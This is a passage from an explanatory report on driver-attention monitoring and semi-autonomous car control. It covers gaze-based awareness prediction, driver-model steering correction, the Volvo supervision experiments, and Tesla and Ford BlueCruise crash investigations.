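The gaze rule did worse than ignoring the driver. (Its three figures are inconsistent if 53% of the road users were unnoticed, since the precision and recall would imply an accuracy of about 34%, but it comes last either way.) The comparison with Honda's model is less fair, because Biswas and colleagues left out the memory score and most of the road users' properties from it, and could fit only 15% of their training data in the computer's memory while training it.

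The simulator also gave the network perfect outlines of road users. When the researchers supplied an ordinary colour image instead, accuracy fell to 54%, because a network of the same size had to find the road users as well. The network also has no information from before its ten-second window. During training, the researchers ignored errors on road users that the driver had noticed earlier than that. On a real drive, the network could flag such road users as missed, including a car that the driver has been following for a minute.

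### From a label to a warning

Suppose a driver meets 100 road users and, as in the test, has not noticed 53 of them. The network would flag about 56, including 15 the driver had already noticed, and would fail to flag 12 the driver had missed. Drivers would not put up with an alert for every flag.

It would also stay silent in some cases when it should warn. Of the 44 road users that the network marks as noticed, drivers have not noticed 12, or 27%. If one of the 44 is a stopped car in the driver's lane, and a miss is again 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the car should warn whenever the chance that the driver hasn't noticed it is above about 2%.

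However, the unnoticed road users in the test were usually further away, and drivers probably miss a much smaller share of those directly in their path. If they miss 5%, and the network's error rates stay the same, Bayes' rule gives a 1.8% chance that the driver has missed a road user marked "noticed", and an 11% chance for one marked "unnoticed". The car should stay silent about the first and warn about the second. The label changes the decision only when drivers miss between about 0.8% and 5.6% of the road users directly in their path. The car should never warn below that range and always warn above it. The real share is unknown, so a designer can't yet tell whether a network this accurate would be worth having.

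Biswas's doctoral thesis, *Eye Gaze for Intelligent Driving* (2024), deals with the excess of flags by estimating how much each road user matters. The software hypothetically changes what a road user does and checks how much this alters the planned path of the driver's car. A cyclist ahead who might swerve would change the plan, while a car driving away on a side street would not. The system then picks out road users that are both important and unnoticed. Biswas demonstrated this on recordings of simulated drives, so no driver received the alerts.

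This filter seems essential, but it adds another source of error. If the software wrongly classifies a pedestrian as irrelevant, it won't warn the driver, even if it has correctly estimated that the driver is unaware of the pedestrian.

### What highlighting does to the driver

Choosing the right road user to warn about helps only if the warning makes the driver notice that road user. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness*, with 20 people supervising a simulated automated car. At some junctions, boxes appeared around selected road users, red for pedestrians and blue for vehicles. The experimenters froze the simulation one second later and asked where all the road users had been. At matching junctions, the same road users had no boxes.

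Drivers correctly placed 60% of the highlighted road users and 52% of the unhighlighted ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.14). But highlighting helped in some situations and hurt in others. In light traffic, with about five road users at the junction, it greatly improved awareness of a pedestrian crossing on the far side (p < 0.0001) and also improved awareness of a car on the far right (p = 0.02). In dense traffic, with about ten, it reduced awareness of cars in the centre of the view (p = 0.02).

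Gao and colleagues suggest that the central cars were already easy to see, and that the boxes added to the load on drivers who had plenty to watch. They may be right, but the evidence for harm is weak. Eight target road users in two traffic densities allow 16 comparisons, and about one would have p < 0.05 by chance. The result for the far pedestrian is too strong to dismiss as chance, but the results at p = 0.02 may be due to chance.

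The experiment tested selective warnings only indirectly, because the boxes marked the same road users whether or not the driver had noticed them. The most relevant comparison is among drivers who had missed a road user at a matching junction. In light traffic, 55% of these drivers noticed the road user at the next matching junction when it had a box, compared with 37% when it didn't. A difference in this direction would be expected if the boxes help, but the overall difference was not statistically significant.

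The junctions also contained road users that never had boxes, and Gao and colleagues don't report how well drivers placed those. A box that draws a driver's attention to one pedestrian could draw it away from a nearby cyclist. A selective warning could then make the driver miss the cyclist while helping them notice the pedestrian, and a system that scored only the highlighted pedestrian would count this as a success.

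## Taking over the steering when the driver is predicted to fail

A warning helps only if the driver notices it and reacts in time. A car that can steer itself away from a hazard avoids that problem, but a needless pull on the wheel bothers a driver more than a needless chime, and it can cause an accident. Between 2012 and 2014, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on a car that corrects the steering only when it predicts that the driver will fail to. The system predicts where the car will go if the driver keeps control, using the driver's posture as evidence. It doesn't estimate which road users the driver has noticed.

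### Why the car needs a model of its driver

Earlier systems calculated every position the car could reach within a given time, without considering what the driver was likely to do, and stepped in if an obstacle lay inside this reachable set. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues, 2017) gives Volvo's City Safety as a successful example. It works below 35 mph and looks 0.5 s ahead.

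The set of positions the car could reach in half a second is small. If the tyres allow a sideways acceleration of 7 m/s², the car can move at most ½ × 7 × 0.5², or 0.9 m, to either side. But braking that starts half a second before impact can stop a car only if it is travelling at about 7 m/s (25 km/h) or less. At 30 m/s the car has to brake 2.1 s ahead, and in that time it could move 15 m to either side, which is more than the width of three motorway lanes. A set covering 2.1 s would nearly always contain another car or a barrier, so the system would intervene constantly.

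The calculation treats the driver as a disturbance that might do anything, including swerving into the barrier. *Semiautonomous Vehicular Control Using Driver Modeling* (2014), by Shia, Gao and colleagues, argues that over longer periods a car can't treat its driver as a "malicious agent". Real drivers end up in only a small part of the reachable set, and which part depends partly on whether they are paying attention.

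### From the driver's posture to a steering correction

Vasudevan, Shia and colleagues (2012), in *Safe semi-autonomous control with enhanced driver modeling*, set out the basic design, which repeats these steps:

1. Sensors record the driver's pose, the car's motion and the surroundings. Bajcsy, in *Cars, Drivers and the Road*, describes tracking the positions of the driver's joints and sensing contact with the steering wheel.
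2. The software finds the smallest set of paths that covers most of what the driver has done before in a similar state and situation.
3. It compares that set with the safe region, which is the part of the road clear of obstacles.
4. If the set lies entirely inside the safe region, the driver's steering passes through unchanged. Otherwise the controller steers, departing from the driver's command as little as possible.

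Driggs-Campbell and colleagues later wrote the prediction step as an optimisation:

minimise area(Δ) subject to P(Δ) ≥ α

Δ is the predicted set, and P(Δ) is the share of recorded paths that stay inside it. With α = 0.9 and 1,000 recorded paths, the software may discard the 100 most unusual and draw the tightest boundary around the rest. (A later formula in the paper would keep only 100 paths, but this one makes the meaning clear.) The recordings must come from one mode of driving, such as an attentive driver keeping to a lane, because a set fitted to attentive and distracted drivers together would fit neither well.

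For the correction, let d be the steering angle that the software expects from the driver at each moment, and u the angle the controller applies. A common way to write the problem is

minimise Σ (u − d)² subject to the car staying in the safe region,

with a model of the car's physics linking the steering to its path. If the car needs at least 2 degrees of left steering to clear an obstacle and the driver is steering straight ahead, then 2, 5 and 10 degrees would all work, and the controller applies 2. If the driver is already steering 3 degrees left, the sum is smallest at zero correction. A controller like this tends to take the car right along the edge of the safe region, so the designers have to draw that region with a margin.

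*An Integrated Framework for Planning and Control of Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Gray, 2013), also from Berkeley, combines threat assessment and control in one optimisation that includes the driver model. The system needs no separate decision about whether to step in, because a correction of zero leaves the driver alone. A related design in *Robust Predictive Control for semi-autonomous vehicles with an uncertain driver model* (Gray, Gao and colleagues, 2013) also allows for error in the driver model by predicting a set of paths instead of one.

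### One drift, two drivers

In this example, a car travelling at 30 m/s is 0.7 m from the edge of its lane and drifting towards it at 0.5 m/s. In recordings, this driver corrects a drift after 1 s when attentive and after 2 s when texting. For simplicity, each correction stops the drift immediately.

| Driver | Corrects after | Sideways drift | Position | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
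| Attentive | 1 s | 0.5 m | 0.2 m inside the line | Nothing |
| Texting | 2 s | 1.0 m | 0.3 m over the line | Steers back |

The cameras facing the road would record the same drift in both cases. Only the evidence about the driver separates them.

The correction is very small if it comes early. Stopping a 0.5 m/s drift within 0.7 m takes a sideways acceleration of 0.5² / (2 × 0.7), or 0.18 m/s², which in a typical car is about half a degree of turn at the steering wheel. If the car waits 1 s to see whether the driver corrects, it has 0.2 m left and needs 0.6 m/s². After 1.3 s it has 0.05 m left and needs 2.5 m/s², which the driver would certainly feel. The prediction therefore lets the car act about a second earlier and more gently, but a car without it could wait for most of that second and still keep to its lane.

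Real drivers don't always react after exactly 1 s. Suppose that an attentive driver corrects within 1.2 s 90% of the time and within 1.8 s 99% of the time. With α = 0.9, the predicted drift is at most 0.6 m and the car does nothing. With α = 0.99, it is at most 0.9 m, and the car steers even though the driver is attentive. Choosing α therefore has much the same effect as choosing the cost threshold described earlier, since a higher α means fewer misses and more false alarms.

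A fixed delay for distracted drivers is also crude. Schmitt, Bieg and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Lane Keeping Behavior of Visually Distracted Drivers Using Inverse Suboptimal Control*, argue that the danger of a distraction depends on the road, the driver's weaknesses and how the driver compensates. Their model, which used recordings of seven drivers in real traffic, predicted lane keeping better than a baseline of established models at different speeds and on different stretches of road. It also generalized better to speeds that were not in its training data. *Modeling of Human Decision Making via Direct and Optimization-based Methods*, a Berkeley thesis, found that people texting on the highway compensated for higher speeds by looking at the phone for shorter periods. A model trained at 15 m/s might therefore overestimate the delay at 30 m/s.

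Some designs base the takeover only on the driver's condition. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives the example of a rule that transfers control to the car's software when the driver's fatigue passes a set level. Used alone, this rule would take control from a tired driver who was staying in the lane on an empty road, whereas the Berkeley design would not.

### How well the predictions held up

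Shia and colleagues tested their system in a driving experiment with several people. They reported that including the driver's pose made the predictions more informative and the interventions more useful.

The group's later work shows more precisely how far a driver model can shrink the reachable set. The group collected its driving data in a simulator on a moving platform, which, according to *Identifying Modes of Intent from Driver Behaviors in Dynamic Environments* (2015), recreates the forces a driver feels on the road. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues recorded 1,000 lane changes by ten people on a straight two-lane road, at 15 to 20 m/s, with one to three other cars. The turn signal showed when drivers switched from keeping their lane to changing it, and the software learned to recognise the switch from the surrounding traffic.

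The researchers then checked whether new paths stayed inside the predicted sets and compared the size of each set with that of a generic set based only on the car's current speed.

| Share of recorded paths the set had to include (α) | Lane keeping: new paths inside | Lane keeping: size against generic set | Lane changing: new paths inside | Lane changing: size against generic set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
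| 100% | 98% | 36% | 84% | 89% |
| 90% | 72% | 28% | 68% | 57% |
| 80% | 63% | 21% | 66% | 49% |
| 50% | 31% | 9% | 48% | 25% |

For a driver keeping to a lane, the model's set was about a third the size of the generic one and still contained nearly every new path, which should mean far fewer needless interventions. For lane changes, the set that included every recorded path was almost as large as the generic one and still missed 16% of the new paths.

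The sets also held fewer new paths than expected from α. A set built to include 90% of the recorded lane-keeping paths held only 72% of the new ones, so a controller that relied on the 90% figure would underestimate how often paths leave the set. The harm is probably limited for lane keeping, because the paths strayed outside the set by a total of only 0.17 m on average, compared with 1.49 m for lane changes.

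This experiment tested the method on drivers' intentions. The researchers meant it to cover texting drivers too, but the experiment didn't test attention. They warn that the predictions are uninformative if the software identifies the wrong mode. In the drift example, if the software mistakes a texting driver for an attentive one, the car crosses the line, while the opposite mistake turns the steering wheel by half a degree. When the correction is that small, it makes sense to treat the driver as distracted if in doubt.

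### Attention as a hidden state

The design described so far sorts the driver into a mode and then acts as if that label were correct. Lam and Sastry, also at Berkeley, instead treated the driver's state as something the car can never observe directly. They used a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard method for choosing actions under uncertainty. The software keeps a probability for each possible driver state, updates those probabilities as evidence arrives, and chooses the action with the best expected result over time.

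The evidence might be the tiny steering corrections that attentive drivers continually make. In this invented example, the probability that a second passes without a correction is 0.3 if the driver is attentive and 0.8 if distracted. Each second, an attentive driver has a 5% chance of becoming distracted, and a distracted driver has a 20% chance of becoming attentive. The car starts with a 0.10 probability that the driver is distracted.

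| Second | Evidence | Probability after allowing for a change of state | Probability after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No correction | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 2 | No correction | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| 3 | No correction | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 4 | Correction | 0.54 | 0.25 |

For the first second, the change of state gives 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.125, and Bayes' rule then gives (0.8 × 0.125) / (0.8 × 0.125 + 0.3 × 0.875) = 0.28. It takes three seconds in a row without a correction to make distraction more likely than not. One correction then lowers the probability sharply, but not to its starting value.

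The car can use the same probability to choose different actions. With the threshold of 0.2 given earlier for a hard stop, it should brake for an imminent hazard as soon as the first second has passed. When the hazard is further off, the method can also consider what an action will reveal about the driver. A chime is only a minor disturbance, and a driver who ignores it is more likely to be distracted, so the car can sound it first and correct the steering only if needed.

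*Learning Latent Traits for Simulated Cooperative Driving Tasks* (2022) models a simulated driver with one state for whether they are distracted or attentive and another for whether an alert has influenced them. The simulated drivers also vary in how cautious and how distractible they are, and the simulation assumes that cautious drivers are keener on help from the car. This may be wrong for some people, since a cautious driver might also trust the software least.

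### Small movements as questions

A car can also gather evidence about a driver's attention by moving. In 2016 Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues at Berkeley studied how an automated car could do this with a human driver in another car. The automated car can edge towards the other driver's lane and watch the response. An attentive driver would probably slow down or move over, while a distracted one would carry on.

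Suppose that 80% of attentive drivers react to the nudge, but only 10% of distracted ones do, and that the automated car starts with a 0.50 probability that the other driver is distracted. If the driver reacts, that probability falls to 0.11. If not, it rises to 0.82. Without the nudge, attentive and distracted drivers would continue at the same speed, so the probability would stay at 0.50.

Such a probe makes sense only if the result would change what the car does next. It also exposes someone who has not agreed to take part to a small risk. A driver who doesn't react may have seen the car and decided not to give way, and the car could mistake that decision for inattention.

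A semi-autonomous car could apply the same idea by putting a light force on the steering wheel and checking whether the driver resists. This would test the driver's grip more than their attention, since they can resist the force while thinking about something else.

### Correcting the command without judging the driver

Parallel autonomy, a rival design developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, corrects any dangerous command without estimating whether the driver is attentive. The software continuously looks for a plan that stays as close as possible to what the driver is doing while keeping the chance of a collision below a limit. It can nudge the driver before a larger correction becomes necessary.

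With this approach, the car doesn't assess the driver, so it needs no camera pointed at their face and can't misread them. It also protects attentive people who make a mistake, such as a driver who checks the mirror properly and still pulls out into a motorcycle. In the drift example, the car could apply the half-degree correction to both drivers, and the attentive one would hardly notice.

The disadvantage appears when the correction has to be large. Moving a car 3 m sideways in T seconds, starting and ending with no sideways speed, takes a peak sideways acceleration of at least 12/T² m/s².

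| Time available | Distance at 30 m/s | Sideways acceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 90 m | 1.3 m/s² |
| 2 s | 60 m | 3.0 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 45 m | 5.3 m/s² |

An attentive driver may plan to start moving over 2 s before reaching an obstacle. A car that doesn't account for the driver's attention must either start at 3 s, which annoys that driver, or wait until 1.5 s, which subjects a distracted driver to a violent swerve. On packed snow, where grip limits acceleration to about 3 m/s², the car must start at least 2 s before the obstacle.

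*Model Predictive Control for Autonomous and Semiautonomous Vehicles* (Gao, 2014) describes a controller that decides when to step in based on how sharp the escape manoeuvre must be. (This is Yiqi Gao of the Berkeley group, not the researcher who tested highlighted road users.) The software keeps replanning a path around the obstacle using clothoids, curves that tighten steadily along their length, and the path gets sharper as the obstacle gets closer. In one simulation with an attentive driver, the controller took over only when the path became aggressive. With a distracted driver it took over sooner, and the path was smoother and safer. This seems the best use of an estimate of the driver's state, because an error changes how early the car acts but doesn't stop it from acting. In tests on an icy track, the car avoided an obstacle this way, though in one run it strayed from its planned path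 because the software's model of the car was inexact, and it had to brake as well.

Parallel autonomy also relies entirely on the car's view of the road. If the sensors report an obstacle that doesn't exist, the car will steer round it, whoever is driving. Estimating the driver's attention could help, because if an attentive driver doesn't try to avoid something, that is evidence that there is nothing to avoid.

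### A fully pressed accelerator in Texas

Cars on sale generally let the driver overrule their assistance, and a driver did so before a fatal crash on 19 June 2026. The main facts come from a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). A 2025 Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street in Katy, Texas, where the speed limit is 30 mph and through traffic has to turn right at the end. In daylight and on a dry road, the car went straight on at more than 70 mph and hit a house. The crash killed a 76-year-old resident, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026).

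Reports differ on which system was in use. Global News' *Tesla driver in fatal Texas crash pressed accelerator 100%, NTSB probe says* (2026) reports that the driver told police the car was on "autopilot", and ABC7 Chicago's *Man charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Texas home, killing woman* (2026) uses the same word in describing court documents. The NTSB identifies the system as Full Self Driving (Supervised), which is a different Tesla system from Autopilot. It is Level 2 despite its name, so the driver remained fully responsible. According to the car's data, the driver had engaged it and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%.

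Fortune (2026) took this to suggest that the self-driving software was not to blame, but the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. According to TTNews, the agency's final report was due 12 to 24 months after the investigation opened in June. Police arrested the driver for manslaughter on 1 July, and as of mid-July he had not entered a plea. The data doesn't show why he pressed the pedal, since pressing the wrong pedal, a medical emergency and a deliberate act would all produce the same reading.

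A car has good reason to defer to the accelerator, because a Level 2 system makes mistakes, such as slowing for no reason on a motorway, and the driver must be able to correct them at once. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) generalises this to an imagined car that predicts its driver's inputs. When the driver makes firm inputs that the car did not predict, the car reduces its support and passes the inputs through more directly. This works if the driver knows something the car doesn't, but if the input is itself a mistake, the car gives way most when the mistake is worst.

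The danger in Katy did not depend on the driver's state of mind. Suppose the right turn had a radius of 10 m and the tyres could provide 7 m/s² of grip. The car could then take the turn at no more than √(7 × 10), or 8.4 m/s (19 mph). Slowing to that speed from 70 mph (31 m/s) takes about 65 m. Once a car travelling at 70 mph is closer to the turn than that, every path it can still take leaves the road. A reachable set calculated without a driver model would have shown this, provided the car knew the road ended.

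Acting on a prediction that the driver will fail is difficult. A car that blocks full throttle because of a faulty map could leave its driver stuck in front of a lorry. A milder rule would keep the pedal working but limit the car to a speed at which it could still stay on the road. LUCI, the wheelchair add-on, already responds this way to a hard push on the joystick, and lifts its limits only when the user presses the override button.

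## Drivers who looked at the obstacle and still hit it

Most of the designs described so far leave drivers alone once the evidence suggests they have seen the hazard, on the assumption that a driver who has seen a stopped car will respond to it. Researchers at Volvo Cars tested this assumption with people supervising a car that steered and kept its distance by itself. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports that 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into an obstacle in their lane while looking at it.

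### Half an hour of good driving, then an obstacle

The participants were Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. Each sat at the wheel of a car that followed another around a Swedish test track at up to 70 km/h. The participant's car drove almost perfectly for half an hour. Then the car in front swerved around an object in the lane, either a full rubbish bag or a balloon shaped like a car, and the participant's car continued towards it without braking or giving a warning.

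Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, later analyzed the videos second by second. The object first came into view about 11 s before the driver's car would reach it. The car in front hid it again at about 8 s, then swerved and revealed it with about 3 s and 60 m to go. That left little time, but enough to avoid a crash. To stop in time from 70 km/h, a driver braking fully at 7 m/s² has to begin about 1.4 s before reaching the object, and 55 of the 76 drivers avoided it, nearly all by steering.

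In a first experiment, 30 other drivers supervised the car with only vague instructions and no reminders, and the car braked for the obstacle on its own. Eleven of them looked away from the road for more than 8 s at a stretch, one for nearly 40 s, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

The other two experiments added countermeasures. All 76 drivers got a reminder if they looked away for too long. The 16 in the second experiment read a two-page manual on the car's limits. The 60 in the third had 30 minutes of training, including a video about an obstacle that the car would not detect. Half of these 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

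| Instructions | Hands-on-wheel rule | Obstacle | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | No | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | No | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | No | Balloon car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Yes | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Yes | Balloon car | 5 of 15 |

The reminders kept people's eyes on the road. Between 15 and 10 s before the obstacle, drivers with reminders looked ahead 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment. But 27% of the trained drivers still crashed, compared with 31% of those who had only read the manual. The hands-on group crashed slightly more often than the group without the rule (30% versus 23%), but with 30 people in each of these two groups, the true effect of the rule could be anything from about 15 percentage points fewer crashes to nearly 30 more. It is clearer that a sizeable minority crashed whatever the researchers tried.

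### Were their eyes really on it?

The researchers judged gaze from video of the driver's face and counted any glance through the windscreen in the direction of travel as eyes on the road. The data therefore show that drivers were facing the obstacle, but not necessarily that they looked directly at it. By this measure, all but one of the 76 watched the road throughout the last 2 s.

The results for the last 5 s are more mixed. In the third experiment, 6 of the 9 drivers who glanced away at least once in that time crashed, compared with 10 of the 51 who kept looking ahead. Most of the 16 drivers who crashed had therefore kept looking ahead.

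### Waiting for the car to act

In interviews, 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to deal with the obstacle. One who hit the bag said, "I thought the car would steer away from the bag." In terms of Endsley's three levels, these drivers perceived the object but failed at projection because they mispredicted what their own car would do.

The timing supports this. Pipkorn and colleagues recorded when each driver first looked surprised, touched the wheel and began to steer, then grouped the drivers by how much they said they had trusted the car to handle the situation. The times are medians, in seconds before the car reached the object.

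| | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First looked surprised | 7.6 | 7.3 |
| Put hands on the wheel, if not already there | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Began to steer | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| Crashed | 21 | 0 |

Both groups reacted to the object at about the same moment, but the high-trust drivers steered 0.8 s later. If the car has to move 2 m sideways to clear the object, starting to steer 1.9 s before reaching it requires a gentle sideways acceleration of about 1.1 m/s². Starting at 1.1 s requires 3.3 m/s², and starting at 0.5 s requires 16 m/s², more than the tyres can provide. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed never steered, and none of them braked.

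Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with predictive processing, a theory in which the brain predicts sensory input and acts when the prediction fails. An obstacle grows faster in the driver's view as the car gets closer. Someone driving by hand brakes or steers when it grows faster than expected. A driver who thinks the car is about to brake waits, because they expect some growth before the braking starts. At constant speed, the rate of growth roughly triples between 1.9 and 1.1 s before impact, so the high-trust drivers were apparently willing to accept a rate about three times as high. The experiment didn't test this theory directly.

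The link with trust is also weaker than it looks in the table. Drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just had to swerve because the car did nothing is unlikely to give it a high score. Also, 25 high-trust drivers avoided the object. They tended to look surprised earlier than the ones who crashed (p = 0.028, which missed the researchers' stricter threshold of 0.01), so some drivers may have crashed because they noticed the object late.

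### Other ways to look and still fail

People can look straight at something and not notice it. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, about half of the people counting basketball passes in a video failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Similarly, a driver can look towards an approaching motorcycle and still pull out in front of it.

Some of this may have happened on the test track. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed the object before the car in front swerved, although all of them had been facing it when it first came into view. It may have been too far away to notice. A bag 0.6 m wide spans about 0.17 degrees at 200 m, roughly a third of the width of the full moon. Victor and colleagues accept that failures of perception are a possible explanation but think the drivers were paying attention and predicted wrongly.

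In a 2003 simulator study of mental distraction, David Strayer and colleagues at the University of Utah found that drivers talking on a hands-free phone were worse at recognising billboards they had looked directly at. Drivers who are deep in conversation or thought also tend to stare at the centre of the road and check the mirrors and pavements less. A monitor that measures attention by the share of time spent looking ahead may therefore rate them more attentive than a driver who is scanning properly.

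| | What the driver gets wrong | What a gaze camera records | What might help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking without seeing | Does not know the object is there | Eyes on the object | Pointing out the object |
| Mental distraction | Takes in less, especially at the sides | Eyes on the centre of the road, little scanning | An early warning, or an end to the distraction |
| Expecting the car to act | Thinks the car will avoid the object | Eyes on the object | Making clear that the car will not act |

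A highlight around the rubbish bag would help a driver who has not seen it, but it would give a driver who is waiting for the car to brake a reason to keep waiting, because it suggests that the car has detected the bag.

*From Awareness to Intent* (Liu and He, 2026) compared displays for this kind of silent failure, in which the car fails to detect a hazard or plans a path into it without warning. In a simulator study with 48 drivers, cues about the surroundings improved awareness most, while showing the car's planned actions increased trust most. More trust would not have helped the Volvo drivers who crashed. Displaying the car's planned actions seems more useful when it shows that the car has no plan to avoid the obstacle ahead.

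### Do hands on the wheel help?

Pipkorn and colleagues found no sign that the hands-on rule made drivers steer sooner (medians of 1.3 s before the object with the rule and 1.6 s without it). Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025, Ergonomics & Human Factors conference) found that drivers with their hands on the wheel did steer sooner when the car drifted out of its lane without warning, after 3.7 s on average compared with 8.5 s for the others. All the hands-on drivers acted before the car crossed the line.

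The two results are compatible. A driver holding the wheel may feel that the steering has gone wrong, and can correct a drift with a small movement. When the car is heading for an object in the middle of its lane, the steering is working normally, so the driver feels nothing unusual through the wheel. A rule requiring hands on the wheel therefore probably protects against steering faults more than against obstacles.

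### The missing comparison with manual driving

The Volvo experiments had no group driving by hand, so they can't show how many people would have hit the bag without automation. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with different hazards. Forty-eight people drove through a simulated town at 30 mph, both by hand and with hands-off Level 2 automation, while pedestrians stepped into the road and oncoming cars turned across their path. The researchers had told them that the automation could not detect any hazards.

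In five of the six types of event, drivers first looked at the hazard equally early with and without automation. In the sixth, they looked earlier with automation, which Lee and colleagues suspect was chance. But when a hazard needed a response, drivers using automation braked or steered 0.6 to 1.1 s later, after the car had travelled another 9 to 14 m. They were also less likely to react to pedestrians who walked up to the kerb and stopped.

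This fits the Volvo result, and Lee and colleagues suggest mismatched expectations as one explanation. Another is that drivers need time to get their hands and feet back to the controls. The instructions may also have contributed, since participants had to keep the automation on as much as possible, which gave them a reason to wait to intervene until a pedestrian stepped out.

### Would a less reliable car keep drivers alert?

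Victor and colleagues argue that half an hour of faultless driving can outweigh what drivers learn in a classroom. If so, drivers might supervise a car better if it made more mistakes. De Winter and Stanton studied automation that needed the driver to step in about every three minutes. Drivers responded quickly to obvious events such as a pedestrian crossing, but often missed failures when the car was moving slowly. The drivers also found automated speed control more frustrating than driving themselves.

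Any gain in alertness may not last. In *How Can I Trust You?*, which tested 40 people with conditional automation, drivers trusted the system less and monitored it more after it failed, but these changes gradually reversed as it worked reliably again. In one of the Volvo experiments, the car drifted into the next lane 15 minutes before the bag appeared. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing, and the car steered itself back after 8 to 18 s, which may have taught them that it corrects its own mistakes.

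A more practical option is to keep the automation reliable but give the driver some of the work. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners of cars with Level 2 systems. Owners whose systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering had 40% to 48% lower odds of saying they would stay hands-off in tricky situations than owners whose systems stop steering. These results are self-reported, and Ford's BlueCruise, which was in use in the fatal San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, also stays on when the driver adjusts the steering.

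### Detecting the failure before the obstacle appears

Because the Volvo had not detected the obstacle, it could not have warned its drivers about it, only judged beforehand whether they were supervising properly. In *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019) looked for signs of poor supervision across the whole half-hour drive of 54 of the participants. Three patterns went with a higher risk of crashing: looking at the road too little, staring too fixedly at its centre, and responding slowly to reminders. An algorithm that combined them was very good at picking out the drivers who crashed. Gaze therefore does carry useful information when it is measured over half an hour and combined with how the driver responds to reminders. But the sample is small, and every drive had the same route and the same kind of ending, so the algorithm needs testing on other roads.

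Steering gives less evidence of a driver's attention when the car makes the small corrections. In manual driving, those corrections can show that the driver is attentive, but a driver who is only supervising may not steer at all.

Pupil size and brain activity are possible alternatives, but the Volvo experiments recorded neither. Pupils widen in dim light as well as with mental effort, and a driver who calmly trusts the car to avoid the bag may not be making any effort. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up the brain's response to something unexpected, but high-trust and low-trust drivers looked surprised at about the same time, so even a perfect surprise detector might not have separated them. Low-trust drivers did reach for the wheel about a second earlier, but by then the object was less than 3 s away.

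### What a steady gaze is worth

The test track probably exaggerated the problem in some ways. There was no other traffic, test leaders sat in the back, and some of the drivers who crashed said hitting the object probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment had decided not to intervene. People might take more care with a real car in front of them. On the other hand, these drivers knew someone was watching and had only half an hour to become complacent. The experiments covered one prototype and one sudden event, so the 28% is not an estimate of how often drivers fail on the road.

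The result still undermines the threshold rule introduced at the start, in which p is the probability that the driver has not noticed the hazard, because that rule assumes that a driver who has noticed will act. For a driver supervising automation, p has to be the probability that the driver will not act in time, whatever the reason. A monitor that treats a steady gaze as proof of awareness might estimate p at 0.01, below the 0.02 at which a warning becomes worthwhile. Among the trained drivers who kept looking ahead for the last 5 s, the probability of not acting in time was about 0.2.

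In its ratings of Level 2 safeguards, IIHS asks that a system keep the driver's eyes on the road and hands on the wheel or ready to take it. Checking hands as well as eyes would not have solved this problem, because seven of the nine drivers who crashed under the hands-on rule had their hands on the wheel. Victor and colleagues conclude that carmakers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is still driving.

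## Two Ford BlueCruise crashes in which the car read the driver wrongly

In early 2024, two American drivers using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit stopped cars at over 70 mph, and three people died. Both were in 2022 Mustang Mach-E electric cars, supervising the same kind of automation as the drivers on the Volvo test track. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered. A camera in each car was tracking the driver's gaze, and its software rated both drivers attentive for the last 5 s before impact. The fullest account of both crashes is the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026).

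### How the monitor judges the driver

Hands-free BlueCruise works at up to 80 mph on motorways that Ford has mapped in detail. It keeps the car in its lane and holds a set speed and following distance. To check that the driver is watching the road, the monitor works as follows:

1. From the camera image, the software estimates which zone the driver is looking at, such as the windscreen, the instrument panel, the centre screen, a side window or the footwell. Only the windscreen counts as attentive.
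2. While the driver's gaze is in any other zone, a timer runs.
3. After 5 s the car shows a warning and sounds a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, where the warning appears, the chime comes 3 s later.
4. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and an alert that the driver can feel.
5. If that fails too, the car brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it can't detect the lane markings.

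Looking at the windscreen for as little as 0.2 s normally resets the timer to zero.

This sequence works for a driver who looks down and stays down. It works much less well for one who keeps glancing up, because the software times only the current look away and keeps no total for the last half-minute. Resetting the timer quickly spares attentive drivers some needless chimes, but a 0.2 s glance is very short. In a laboratory study that the NTSB cites, younger participants needed about 0.25 s of road video to spot hazards with 80% accuracy, and older ones about 0.45 s. Half of those clips contained a hazard. In another study only 1% did, which is still far more often than drivers meet stopped cars on a motorway, and participants who saw brief clips missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards.

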